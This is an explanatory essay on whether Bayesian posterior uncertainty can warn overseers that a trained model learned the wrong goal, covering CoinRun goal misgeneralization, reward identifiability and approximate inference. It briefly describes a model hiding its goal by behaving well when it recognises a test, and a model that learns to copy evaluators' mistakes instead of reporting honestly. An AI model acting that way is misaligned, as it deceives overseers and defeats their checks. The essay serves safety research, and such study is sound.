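# Whether training-time posterior uncertainty can warn overseers that a model has learned the wrong goal

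## What would the warning detect, and how would it work?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained model stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers intended. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the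 level.

The intended goal, "collect the coin", and a proxy goal, "go right", earned the same reward on every training level, so training did not distinguish between them. Bayesian methods could reveal this ambiguity before anyone relies on the agent. They aim to track all the models consistent with the training data, whereas ordinary training produces only one. If some of those models would collect a moved coin and others would run past it, their disagreement would show that training had not determined the goal. An overseer, whoever decides whether to deploy a trained model, could check for that disagreement.

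### A wrong goal from a correct reward

The CoinRun reward had no flaw, because the agent got points only for the coin. The central claim of *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is that a correct specification can still produce a wrong goal, because several goals may fit the same feedback. In misspecification, by contrast, the designers reward the wrong thing to begin with. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two can occur together. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain the difference, and describes alignment as an open scientific problem.

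Goal misgeneralization also differs from a loss of capability. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent acting at random.

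Langosco and colleagues turn this contrast into a test by asking whether pursuit of some reward explains the behaviour better than a fixed rule from observations to actions does. If it does, and the agent earns low reward in the new setting, they classify this as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading reliably to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for paths imitating an agent that had lost its way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the definition sets no threshold for "low reward", and Shah and colleagues add a requirement that the model be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting.

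Changing the training levels can remove the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved how the agents behaved when the coin was moved. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment over ten random seeds. Their original agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it was probably hitting coins by accident. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

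The 2% figure does not hold generally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three similar grid-world games. In two of them, standard training kept producing the proxy goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals, while in the third about 1% was enough. They say a level fails to distinguish the goals if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. They call a level a distinguishing situation if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin.

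### Posteriors and disagreement

Underspecification means that several functions fit the training data equally well but differ on other inputs. Shah and colleagues give a small example in which an assistant scores flights by price, number of stops and whether they leave at night, using weights that reproduce a traveller's past choices. The weights −1, −5 and −3 fit those choices and describe someone who dislikes all three, but the weights 1, −5 and 2 fit just as well and describe someone who enjoys paying more and flying at night.

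A Bayesian treatment assigns probabilities to such alternatives. It starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the network's weights w before any data. The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well the weights account for the training data D. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior p(w | D), the distribution after the data. To predict an output y for an input x, one averages over all settings of the weights:

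p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the Bayesian model average. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so researchers average over a handful of sampled models, as *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) explains. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, describes ordinary training as a bet on one hypothesis and argues that it is an especially poor bet for deep networks, because so many different solutions perform well on their data.

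The spread of the posterior represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty is often also defined as the kind that more data will remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows that this depends on where the data come from. In Young's example, a hidden bit fixes the labels in region A, but all the training data come from region B, where the labels are random regardless of the bit. Uncertainty about a label in region A stays at exactly one bit no matter how much training data is added from region B, but a single observation from region A removes it. CoinRun is similar. Another million levels with the coin at the end would give no direct evidence about what to do when the coin is elsewhere.

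The usual measure of disagreement uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero for a certain prediction and one bit for a fifty-fifty choice between two actions. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, give the standard formula for a set of sampled models:

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

This estimates the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of model. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) writes it in terms of the model's index in the set, so it measures how much learning which model was drawn would tell you about the action. The calculation is short with two models and two actions, left and right.

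| Chance of going right (model A, model B) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90%, 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 60%, 40% | 1 bit | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 100%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two models that choose opposite actions with certainty give the largest possible value, one bit. Two models that each give both actions a 50% chance produce the same average prediction with no disagreement, so the average alone is useless as a warning. In the 60–40 case, the models lean in opposite directions but the measure stays near zero, a weakness that Gillis and Trappenberg report among several published criticisms. This weakness could matter for game-playing agents, since common training methods (including the one used for CoinRun) give a small bonus for keeping actions random. In the last row, both models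 run confidently past the coin. No measure of disagreement can detect this kind of shared error, because every sampled model makes the same mistake.

### From disagreement to a warning

In their discussion of remedies, Shah and colleagues suggest representing all the functions that behave well on the training data and deferring to humans where those functions disagree. This could serve as a check before deployment.

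1. Sample several models that fit the training data. They can come from an approximate posterior, or from a deep ensemble, which is a set of networks trained separately on the same task from different random seeds.
2. Run the models on situations more varied than the training set. Nobody has to know the right behaviour there or supply a reward.
3. Measure the disagreement in each situation.
4. Where it is high, inspect what the models do. Then either settle the matter with new training examples or withhold the model.

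The third step requires choosing how to combine disagreement across frames. For most of a CoinRun level, both goals call for moving right, even when the coin has moved. The two kinds of agent act differently only near the coin, where only one jumps for it. Averaging the disagreement over every frame would make this difference hard to detect, so an overseer would do better to look for peaks or compare where each agent ends up.

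An alarm would also mean only that training permitted models that behave differently here, not that this model has the wrong goal. The network the overseer plans to deploy might be one of those that fetch the coin. The alarm would still be useful, because good training scores had given no reason to think that the permitted models would differ.

Several other kinds of uncertainty are easy to mistake for this one. For example, a single network can be unsure of its next action, giving half its probability to jumping and half to waiting. This is weak evidence about its goal, because an agent may be sure of every step as it runs past the coin, or hesitate between two equally good routes while heading for it.

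Sampling models instead measures uncertainty about which function training produces. A different random seed might have yielded a network that behaves the same on the training levels but differently on new ones.

Observing the actions of one fixed network does not settle which goal describes its function. Langosco and colleagues also write down a posterior over possible goals given the agent's behaviour, which is separate from the posterior over weights. Their CoinRun agent might have learned "move right" or "move to the wall", so they tested it with a permeable end wall. The agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right". But the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So different parts of one network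 can support different descriptions of its goal.

Measuring disagreement among sampled models requires no such description, since it only compares their actions. But after the alarm, someone must still judge whether the models differ in their goals or in something trivial.

### What the warning needs

First, among the models that fit the data, those that pursue the intended goal must hold a reasonable share of the posterior probability. Shah and colleagues warn that Bayesian averaging may depend heavily on the chosen prior. The share may be small, since Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than intended goals, because proxies often rest on simpler features or bring reward more frequently. If one sampled model in ten goes for the coin and the rest run past it, each with certainty, the disagreement is 0.47 bits, but it falls to 0.08 bits if only one in a hundred goes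 for the coin.

The samples must also include those models. If they hold 5% of the posterior probability, five independent samples would include none of them 77% of the time, and it would take 59 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Gillis and Trappenberg put the point of diminishing returns for deep ensembles at about five members. That may be enough for accuracy and calibration, but it is too few to reliably find a goal that only a small minority of models learned.

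This calculation assumes honest draws from the posterior, and Young gives reasons to doubt that separately trained networks provide them. In one of Young's settings, the best prediction is a hedge between the alternatives, and every well-trained network learns the same hedge. Across ensembles of eight small networks, measured disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. CoinRun is probably closer to Young's other setting, where many solutions fit a fixed training set exactly. For a linear model in that setting, the ensemble's spread depends on the size of the random starting weights and matches the posterior only if that size happens to match the prior.

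Even perfect samples would agree unless someone tested them in a situation that distinguishes between them. Shah and colleagues consider it a core problem that every relevant kind of variety is hard to anticipate, because so many features of the world stay constant throughout training. Their example is an assistant that learned to book restaurant tables before the pandemic.

One objection is that an overseer who thinks of moving the coin could simply add levels with the coin moved to the training set, and a few percent of these might fix the problem entirely. I think this is right about CoinRun, where moving the coin is easy and the reward is still correct afterwards.

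The warning would be more useful where a simulator or a stream of real inputs supplies many new situations, but nobody knows which of them matter and correct rewards for them are scarce. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy, which steers training towards levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward, depends on a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels, whereas measuring disagreement between models does not. An overseer could also keep measuring after deployment and call in a human when the models disagree, as help-seeking agents in CoinRun do. However, a model that hides its goal might behave well whenever it recognises a test.

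Finally, false alarms must be rare enough for overseers to act on the warnings. Models can disagree because one jumps a moment earlier than another, or because an unfamiliar level confuses them all in different ways. Shah and colleagues note that a system which demands unanimous agreement may be too conservative to use. When few situations distinguish the goals, most alarms can be false. For example, if 10 of 1,000 test situations distinguish the goals, and an alarm catches 9 of those but also goes off in 5% of the others, the overseer gets about 59 alarms, of which about 50 have nothing to do with goals. Someone can check 59 video clips of a platform game in an afternoon, but the same proportions over a million long transcripts would leave about 59,000 to read.

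## What would an exact posterior say about a goal the training data leave open?

Every practical method only approximates the posterior, but a warning could fail even if an overseer could compute the posterior exactly and draw unlimited samples from it. When the training data fit both the intended goal and a proxy goal, the samples will disagree wherever the goals call for different behaviour, provided the prior gives both goals substantial probability. If the prior strongly favours the proxy, the samples will mostly agree on it, however much training data there is.

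### Why more of the same data does not help

Let A be a function that pursues the intended goal and B one that pursues the proxy. Bayes' rule gives their relative probability after training:

p(A | D) / p(B | D) = [p(D | A) / p(D | B)] × [p(A) / p(B)]

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better A predicts the data than B does. If A and B behave identically on every training input, the ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. Each additional input of this kind multiplies the ratio by 1, so adding more of them doesn't change the odds.

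*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) gives the general form of this argument. It splits a model's parameters into two parts, θ₁ and θ₂, and calls θ₂ nonidentifiable if the data do not change the distribution of θ₂ given θ₁. This happens exactly when the likelihood does not depend on θ₂. A prior makes it possible to calculate a posterior anyway, but the data remain uninformative about some of the parameters.

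The argument needs an extra step for agents that learn from rewards, because a reward is not a probability of data. One option is to make a policy's likelihood proportional to exp(β × total reward), where β sets how strongly reward affects the likelihood. Two policies that earn the same total reward then have the same likelihood, so the same argument applies.

The tie has to be exact, though. Suppose B predicts each training level better than A by a factor of only 1.001 for some reason unrelated to coins, perhaps because it takes a slightly more typical path. Over the 100,000 levels of the CoinRun experiment, this compounds to a factor of about 10⁴³, which would outweigh any reasonable prior. An exact posterior would then give A almost no probability.

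### Two features that always appear together

A linear model gives an example in which the warning works. Let y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise, where x₁ indicates whether a coin is present, x₂ indicates the end of the level, and y is how good the situation is. Both features equal 1 in all 100 training points. The prediction depends only on the coin with weights (1, 0) and only on the end of the level with weights (0, 1), yet both sets of weights predict y = 1 on every training point.

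Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the noise also have variance 1. The posterior is then Gaussian too, and its covariance matrix Σ is the inverse of the prior precision plus the contribution of the data:

Σ = [[101, 100], [100, 101]]⁻¹ = (1/201) × [[101, −100], [−100, 101]]

The variance of the model's prediction at an input x is xᵀΣx. At (1, 1) this gives (101 + 101 − 200)/201, or about 0.01, and at (1, 0) it gives 101/201, or about 0.50. For a new measurement of y, the noise variance of 1 would be added to both. As the amount of data grows, the variance at (1, 1) keeps falling toward 0, while the variance at (1, 0) levels off at 0.50.

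| Training points | Variance at (1, 1) | Variance at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.50 |

The data tightly constrain the sum w₁ + w₂ but carry no information about the difference w₁ − w₂, whose variance is 2 both before and after training. If the training labels average 1, the mean prediction for a coin on its own is about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The coin-seeker's answer, 1, and the proxy's answer, 0, are both within one standard deviation of that mean. The exact posterior therefore does warn overseers here, because its variance is 50 times higher on the separated input than on a familiar one. A temperature below 1 would shrink both variances by the same factor. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights would return only the posterior mean, with both weights near 0.5,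 and would not show that the data left the difference undetermined.

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for neural networks. If every training input satisfies some linear equation, such as x₁ − x₂ = 0, and the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors, then the posterior over those weights along that direction is exactly the prior. The simplest example is MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images whose corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to those pixels always multiply zero and the data cannot affect them. In networks sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method, these weights looked like random draws from the prior, whereas ordinary training pushed them to zero.

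They studied the effect because it damages accuracy. On heavily pixelated photographs, the Bayesian average of a larger network classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network, even though the Bayesian average was more than five points better on clean images. The random weights are useful for a warning because they should make sampled networks disagree when something appears where it never did in training. But the weights respond to noise in the corner of an image as readily as to anything that matters.

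As a remedy, Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with very little variance along directions in which the training inputs never vary. This prior made the networks considerably more accurate on many kinds of corrupted image. It would also remove most of the warning, because the samples would all ignore the new feature. An overseer who wants disagreement and a developer who wants accuracy may therefore want different priors.

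The theorem also applies most directly to raw inputs, whereas a network must learn to detect a coin and a wall from pixels. Izmailov and colleagues give a version for learned features that is conditional on the earlier layers. If those layers are held fixed and a hidden unit outputs zero on every training input, the posterior equals the prior along some direction in the next layer's weights.

The linear example relied on giving both weights the same prior variance. If the prior variance of the coin's weight is 0.01 instead, and everything else is unchanged, the posterior variance is 0.0099 at both (1, 1) and (1, 0), so the alarm does not go off. The model predicts 0.01 for a coin on its own, about ten standard deviations below the intended answer.

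In this version, the uncertainty about w₁ − w₂ falls from 1.01 to 0.05, although no observation separated the two features. Sosa and colleagues warn that beliefs about a parameter can change even when the data do not identify it. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) likewise shows how a prior that links two parameters lets data about one inform the other. Here the prior makes a large w₁ very unlikely, so once the data show that the weights sum to about 1, w₂ has to account for nearly all of the total. The posterior narrows because it combines evidence about the sum with an assumption about the coin.

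### A prior that gives the intended goal 2%

Going for the coin or running past it is closer to a choice between discrete options. Suppose only two functions fit the training levels, "collect the coin" with a prior probability of 2% and "go right" with 98%. If the coin is always at the end of the level, the posterior probabilities are still 2% and 98% after any amount of training.

An overseer who draws five samples from this posterior has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of including a coin-seeker. Otherwise, all five agents run past the moved coin. Their agreement should not reassure the overseer much, because at 95% confidence, five unanimous samples rule out only a dissenting share above 45%. The overseer would need 149 samples for a 95% chance of including at least one coin-seeker.

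The posterior follows correctly from the prior and the data, but it is easy to misread. A prior over network weights describes which functions a network represents easily, and contains no information about what the designers want. The 98% may be an excellent forecast of what training will produce, but it is no reason to think that the designers wanted the agent to go right.

The coin goal's share of the posterior can also be small when the prior seems to favour neither goal. Many different networks pursue each goal, and only those that fit the training data matter. Suppose the prior gives 10% to coin-seeking networks and 10% to right-going ones. If one in 20 of the right-going networks can complete the training levels, but only one in 1,000 of the coin-seekers can, because they must also learn to recognise a coin, then the posterior odds are 50 to 1 against the coin, which gives it a share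 of about 2%, as in the earlier case. Which goals ordinary training favours has to be tested by experiment.

A little distinguishing evidence would shift an exact posterior quickly. Suppose a training level has its coin in the middle, and the coin-seeking function gives the rewarded behaviour there 100 times the probability that the other function does. One such level raises the coin-seeking function's probability from 2% to 67%, and a second raises it to 99.5%. Ordinary training needed far more distinguishing levels than this in two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world games. An exact posterior would therefore use distinguishing data well, but it cannot compensate for a complete lack of it.

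### From weights to functions to goals

So far, each set of weights has stood for one function and each function for one goal. Neither match is so tidy in practice.

Many settings of the weights give the same function. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change any output, and a layer of 256 units has 256! such orderings. With the common ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves every output the same. Two samples can therefore have very different weights and behave identically on every input, so an overseer should compare their outputs. For the same reason, a wide posterior over weights is not in itself a warning.

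Going from a function to a goal raises a similar problem, best known from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from an expert's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much of the reward can be inferred from even unlimited data of this kind. It groups together all the rewards that would produce the same data. The ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward in the group leads to the same result there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the same observation, that several rewards typically remain consistent with even infinite data.

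Potential shaping is one harmless kind of ambiguity. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which a reward's value is multiplied for each step of delay. This resembles rewarding the agent for each step towards the coin and penalising it for each step back. Over a whole path, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same in every environment.

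Another kind is harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads to outcome X or outcome Y with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of 11 for X and −9 for Y, so an agent that maximises average reward would behave the same under either. If X instead happens 40% of the time, the first reward still averages 1 but the second averages −1, so an agent maximising the second may start to avoid the action.

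Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of the outcomes change, a reward that fits the original data perfectly can have any average value. The proof requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action, and the problem disappears for simpler rewards. The researchers suggest collecting data in several environments to reduce the ambiguity.

Langosco and colleagues relate these results to wrong goals using Amin and Singh's earlier distinction between representational and experimental unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability covers changes, such as doubling every reward, that never affect what an agent should do. Experimental unidentifiability, which can produce goal misgeneralization, arises when two reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in every situation observed so far but different behaviour optimal somewhere else. Comparing sampled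 models by their actions avoids counting representational differences, since agents whose goals differ only in scale act alike.

To say which goal an agent pursues, someone still has to infer a reward from its behaviour, and the test for goal-directedness that Langosco and colleagues use does so explicitly. For a path τ through the environment, it compares two averages:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

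p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first, the agent mixture, averages over possible rewards R, and the second, the device mixture, averages over fixed rules d that map observations to actions, each with a prior η. When the agent mixture explains the path τ better, Bayes' rule gives a posterior over the agent's goals, η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) η(R).

Their test used a 20-by-20 grid in which every accessible square was equally likely to be the goal. The agent model allowed for random steps and averaged over every possible rate of random steps. A device detected only whether the square it faced was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

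The same cancellation applies here. While the goal stays in its old place, each path is equally probable under the rewards "reach the goal" and "reach that square", so only a path from a grid with a moved goal can separate them. After an alarm, an overseer could use such paths to infer a goal for each sampled model, which would help filter out models that disagree only about when to jump. However, Langosco and colleagues say that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. A small grid has at most 400 squares to consider as goals, but nobody has a comparable list of possible goals for a language model.

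### A posterior over what the designers want

Since a prior over weights contains no information about what the designers want, one could instead put probabilities directly on their possible objectives. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the reward a designer writes down as evidence about what the designer wants. Their central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true objective. They make no such assumption about other environments.

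In their model, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as time spent on grass. Let w be a candidate for the true weights and w̃ the weights that the designer wrote. Let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment M̃. The posterior is then:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

Here β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards, and Z(w) accounts for the other rewards the designer could have written. The formula depends on the written reward only through the behaviour it leads to in training.

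Their running example is a robot that must reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The training map contains no lava, so the lava feature is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The weight on lava therefore drops out of both the exponent and Z(w). If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior equals its prior. The mathematics is the same as for the black corner pixels.

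The robot can act on this uncertainty by sampling several reward functions from the posterior and choosing the path with the highest worst-case reward across them. Maximising the average reward would not work because it is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function, which discards the uncertainty. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added lava to 5% of the test map, the cautious robot reliably avoided it in the simplest version of the task. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove through it.

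A second version of the task closely resembles the linear example. Two sensors agree about every type of terrain during training, but in the test, one registers lava as grass and the other registers it as the target. The posterior leaves open which sensor matters, so the robot heads for a target that both sensors identify correctly.

Sampling is a problem here too. The robot did much better when it took the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that the whole-path version did worse because a single sampled reward had to capture the danger of every type of terrain at once. In a harder version, the robot saw 50 raw numbers per square and had no feature for lava. It still avoided most of the lava when the written reward was a linear function of those numbers, but did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could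 mistake lava for the target.

The method also has a drawback, which CoinRun illustrates. The CoinRun reward was correct, so a planner that took it literally would fetch the coin even after it was moved. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat rewards that would produce similar behaviour in training as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote, so their robot would be unsure whether the coin or the wall mattered. This caution makes sense when the designer may have left something out, but it discards good information if the reward is complete. It also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that happen to be good, such as a giant pot of gold. And the method cannot recover the true reward if the prior gives no weight to anything close to it.

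More varied evidence can distinguish between rewards that fit the existing data equally well. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments. The method treats these as independent evidence about one true reward and multiplies their likelihoods, so an environment with lava can settle what the others leave open. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the same posterior and requires only a prior over rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. Both methods still need a person who can say what good behaviour would be in the environments that matter.

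### When the overseer cannot judge the answer

That requirement fails when an AI system knows more than the people who check its answers. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train a system to report its beliefs honestly about things its developers cannot observe. They begin with a general result about goals, which uses two definitions. A training environment is ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies on every training distribution. The objectives diverge substantially if, on some other distribution, every policy optimal for the second objective does very badly on the first objective.

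They prove that if both conditions hold, and training may produce any agent that performs optimally on the training distributions, then it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. Because of the ambiguity, an agent that is optimal for the second objective everywhere is also optimal for the first objective throughout training. Training may therefore produce this agent, which fails outside training.

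Friedl and colleagues then apply this to a model that judges whether computer code is correct. Human engineers supply the training labels, all of which are right. The model might learn to report its own best judgement, or it might learn to predict what an engineer would say. The two give different answers only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. They conclude that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

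The theorem's key assumption is that the training strategy is indifferent between the agents that do well in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, training may produce either. The theorem therefore shows that training could produce the wrong kind of agent, but not how likely this is. It would apply both to a method that produced the honest model 98% of the time and to one that did so 2% of the time. It would not apply if developers knew that their method never produced the wrong kind of agent. The theorem also requires the two objectives to have exactly the same optimal policies in training.

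A posterior could supply the missing probabilities, and the theorem doesn't rule out detecting the ambiguity. Honest models and models that predict the engineer would give different answers about the subtle bugs. If a set of samples contained both kinds, overseers could notice the disagreement without knowing the right answer.

Resolving the disagreement would be harder. In CoinRun, an overseer can watch the video and see which agent missed the coin. Here the engineer would look at the code, find no bug and side with the model that predicts engineers. Adding that verdict to the training data would make the data favor the wrong model. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in training is dishonest and copies the evaluator. This second result also requires, among other things, that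 the model's answers affect only its own reward and that the best policy depends on the state of the environment. Each mistaken label lowers the likelihood of the honest model, so an overseer who responded to alarms by collecting more labels could end up with posterior samples that all agree on the wrong answer.

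## How closely do practical methods match the exact posterior?

In the linear example, the exact posterior's variance was 50 times higher for a coin on its own than for a coin at the end of a level. The approximations used for real networks keep different parts of the posterior, and some of those that need the least compute lose this difference completely.

### Approximations built around one network

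Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. In the mean-field version, q gives every weight its own Gaussian, independent of all the others. Training then has to find a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. It does so by maximising

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

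The first term is high when weights drawn from q explain the data well. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights from q and averages their outputs.

The warning in the linear example came from a correlation between the weights, which independent Gaussians cannot represent. A high w₁ had to go with a low w₂. If both weights kept their true spread without that correlation, their sum would vary far too much to fit the data, so the best mean-field solution narrows both distributions. With 100 training points, each weight has a variance of 1/101. A coin on its own then gets a variance of 0.01, half that of a familiar input, whereas the exact posterior gives it 0.50. The mean-field variance also keeps falling as training levels are added, although none of them contains evidence about separated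 coins.

The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network at a peak of the posterior. It measures how sharply the log posterior curves there and fits a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of that curvature. Directions with sharp curvature get little variance, while directions the data don't constrain keep the variance of the prior. In the linear example the approximation is exact because the posterior is Gaussian.

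For a network with 11 million weights, however, the full curvature matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries, so practitioners simplify it. In the linear example, keeping only the diagonal gives the same variances as mean-field inference. Another common shortcut is to apply the method only to the last layer, but Gillis and Trappenberg point out that this ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute. If those layers never learned to represent a coin, resampling the last layer cannot produce an agent that seeks one.

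Monte Carlo dropout needs even less work. Ordinary dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing this after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and treats the spread of the outputs as uncertainty. Every run uses the same trained weights with some of them missing, so the runs are closely related. The dropout rate also sets the size of the uncertainty, regardless of the data.

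*On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that mean-field inference and dropout both limit the variance between two inputs in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. With dropout on the hidden units, the variance on the straight line between the inputs never exceeds the larger of the variances at its ends. With mean-field inference, the variance along certain lines never exceeds the sum of the variances at the ends. Where these limits apply, low variance at both ends therefore means low variance between them. The reason is again the missing correlations, which would let the contributions of different units cancel near the data points but not between them.

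They also trained such networks on two separate clusters of points. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave markedly more uncertainty in the gap than near the data, while mean-field inference and dropout were as confident in the gap as at the clusters. Deeper networks can represent any pattern of variance in principle, but Foong and colleagues found that training could still fail to find the right one. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) is more favourable to depth, reporting that a three-layer mean-field network had significant uncertainty in the gap, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. A linearised form of the Laplace approximation did far better than mean-field inference in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019). Such gaps matter to an overseer because a distinguishing situation can lie between familiar ones. A coin in the middle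 of a level would be an example for an agent trained only on levels with the coin at one end or the other.

All of these methods describe the posterior near a single solution. Suppose coin-seeking networks and right-going networks form two separate peaks of the posterior. Laplace and dropout cover only the peak that training found. Variational inference usually settles on one peak too, because its objective heavily penalises q for putting probability in the empty region between them. All the sampled networks would then pursue the same goal, even if the posterior were split evenly between the two.

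### Sampling and ensembles

Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, moves through the posterior instead of fitting a shape to it. It repeats one update many times and saves the weights at intervals:

w ← w + (ε/2) × gradient + noise

Here ε is the step size, the gradient is of the log posterior, estimated from a small batch of data, and the noise is Gaussian with variance ε. The noise keeps the weights from settling at a peak, and for very small steps they spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Practical step sizes introduce errors, because the small batches add their own noise and the method skips the accept-or-reject test that corrects errors in exact samplers. A chain of samples may also never leave the region where it began.

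The members of a deep ensemble, by contrast, start from different random weights and can end up at different peaks of the posterior, so one can treat them as samples from it. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) lists ensembles among "particle" methods, which represent the whole distribution with a finite set of networks. But each member is a single point at the top of its peak, so the ensemble doesn't capture the spread around that peak. Each member also counts equally, so a goal's share of the ensemble depends on how often training finds it, which may not match its share of the posterior.

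The posterior in the linear example has only one peak, so every member of an ensemble trained with a penalty on large weights ends up at the posterior mean, and the members don't disagree. Anchored ensembles, which Gillis and Trappenberg also cover, restore the disagreement by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards zero.

| Method (linear example, 100 training points) | Variance at (1, 1), coin at the end | Variance at (1, 0), coin alone |
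|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Laplace, full matrix | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Laplace, diagonal only | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| Ensemble with a weight penalty | 0 | 0 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.00005 | 0.50 |

### A reference posterior for real networks

A model with two weights cannot show how much these defects matter in practice. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) therefore approximated the posterior of realistic networks as accurately as they could, however much computation it took. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape where lower ground is more probable. Each round gives the particle a random push, follows it for many tiny steps, and then accepts or rejects its final position. The many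 steps make a long path, so successive samples are less alike. Every step computes the gradient on the whole training set.

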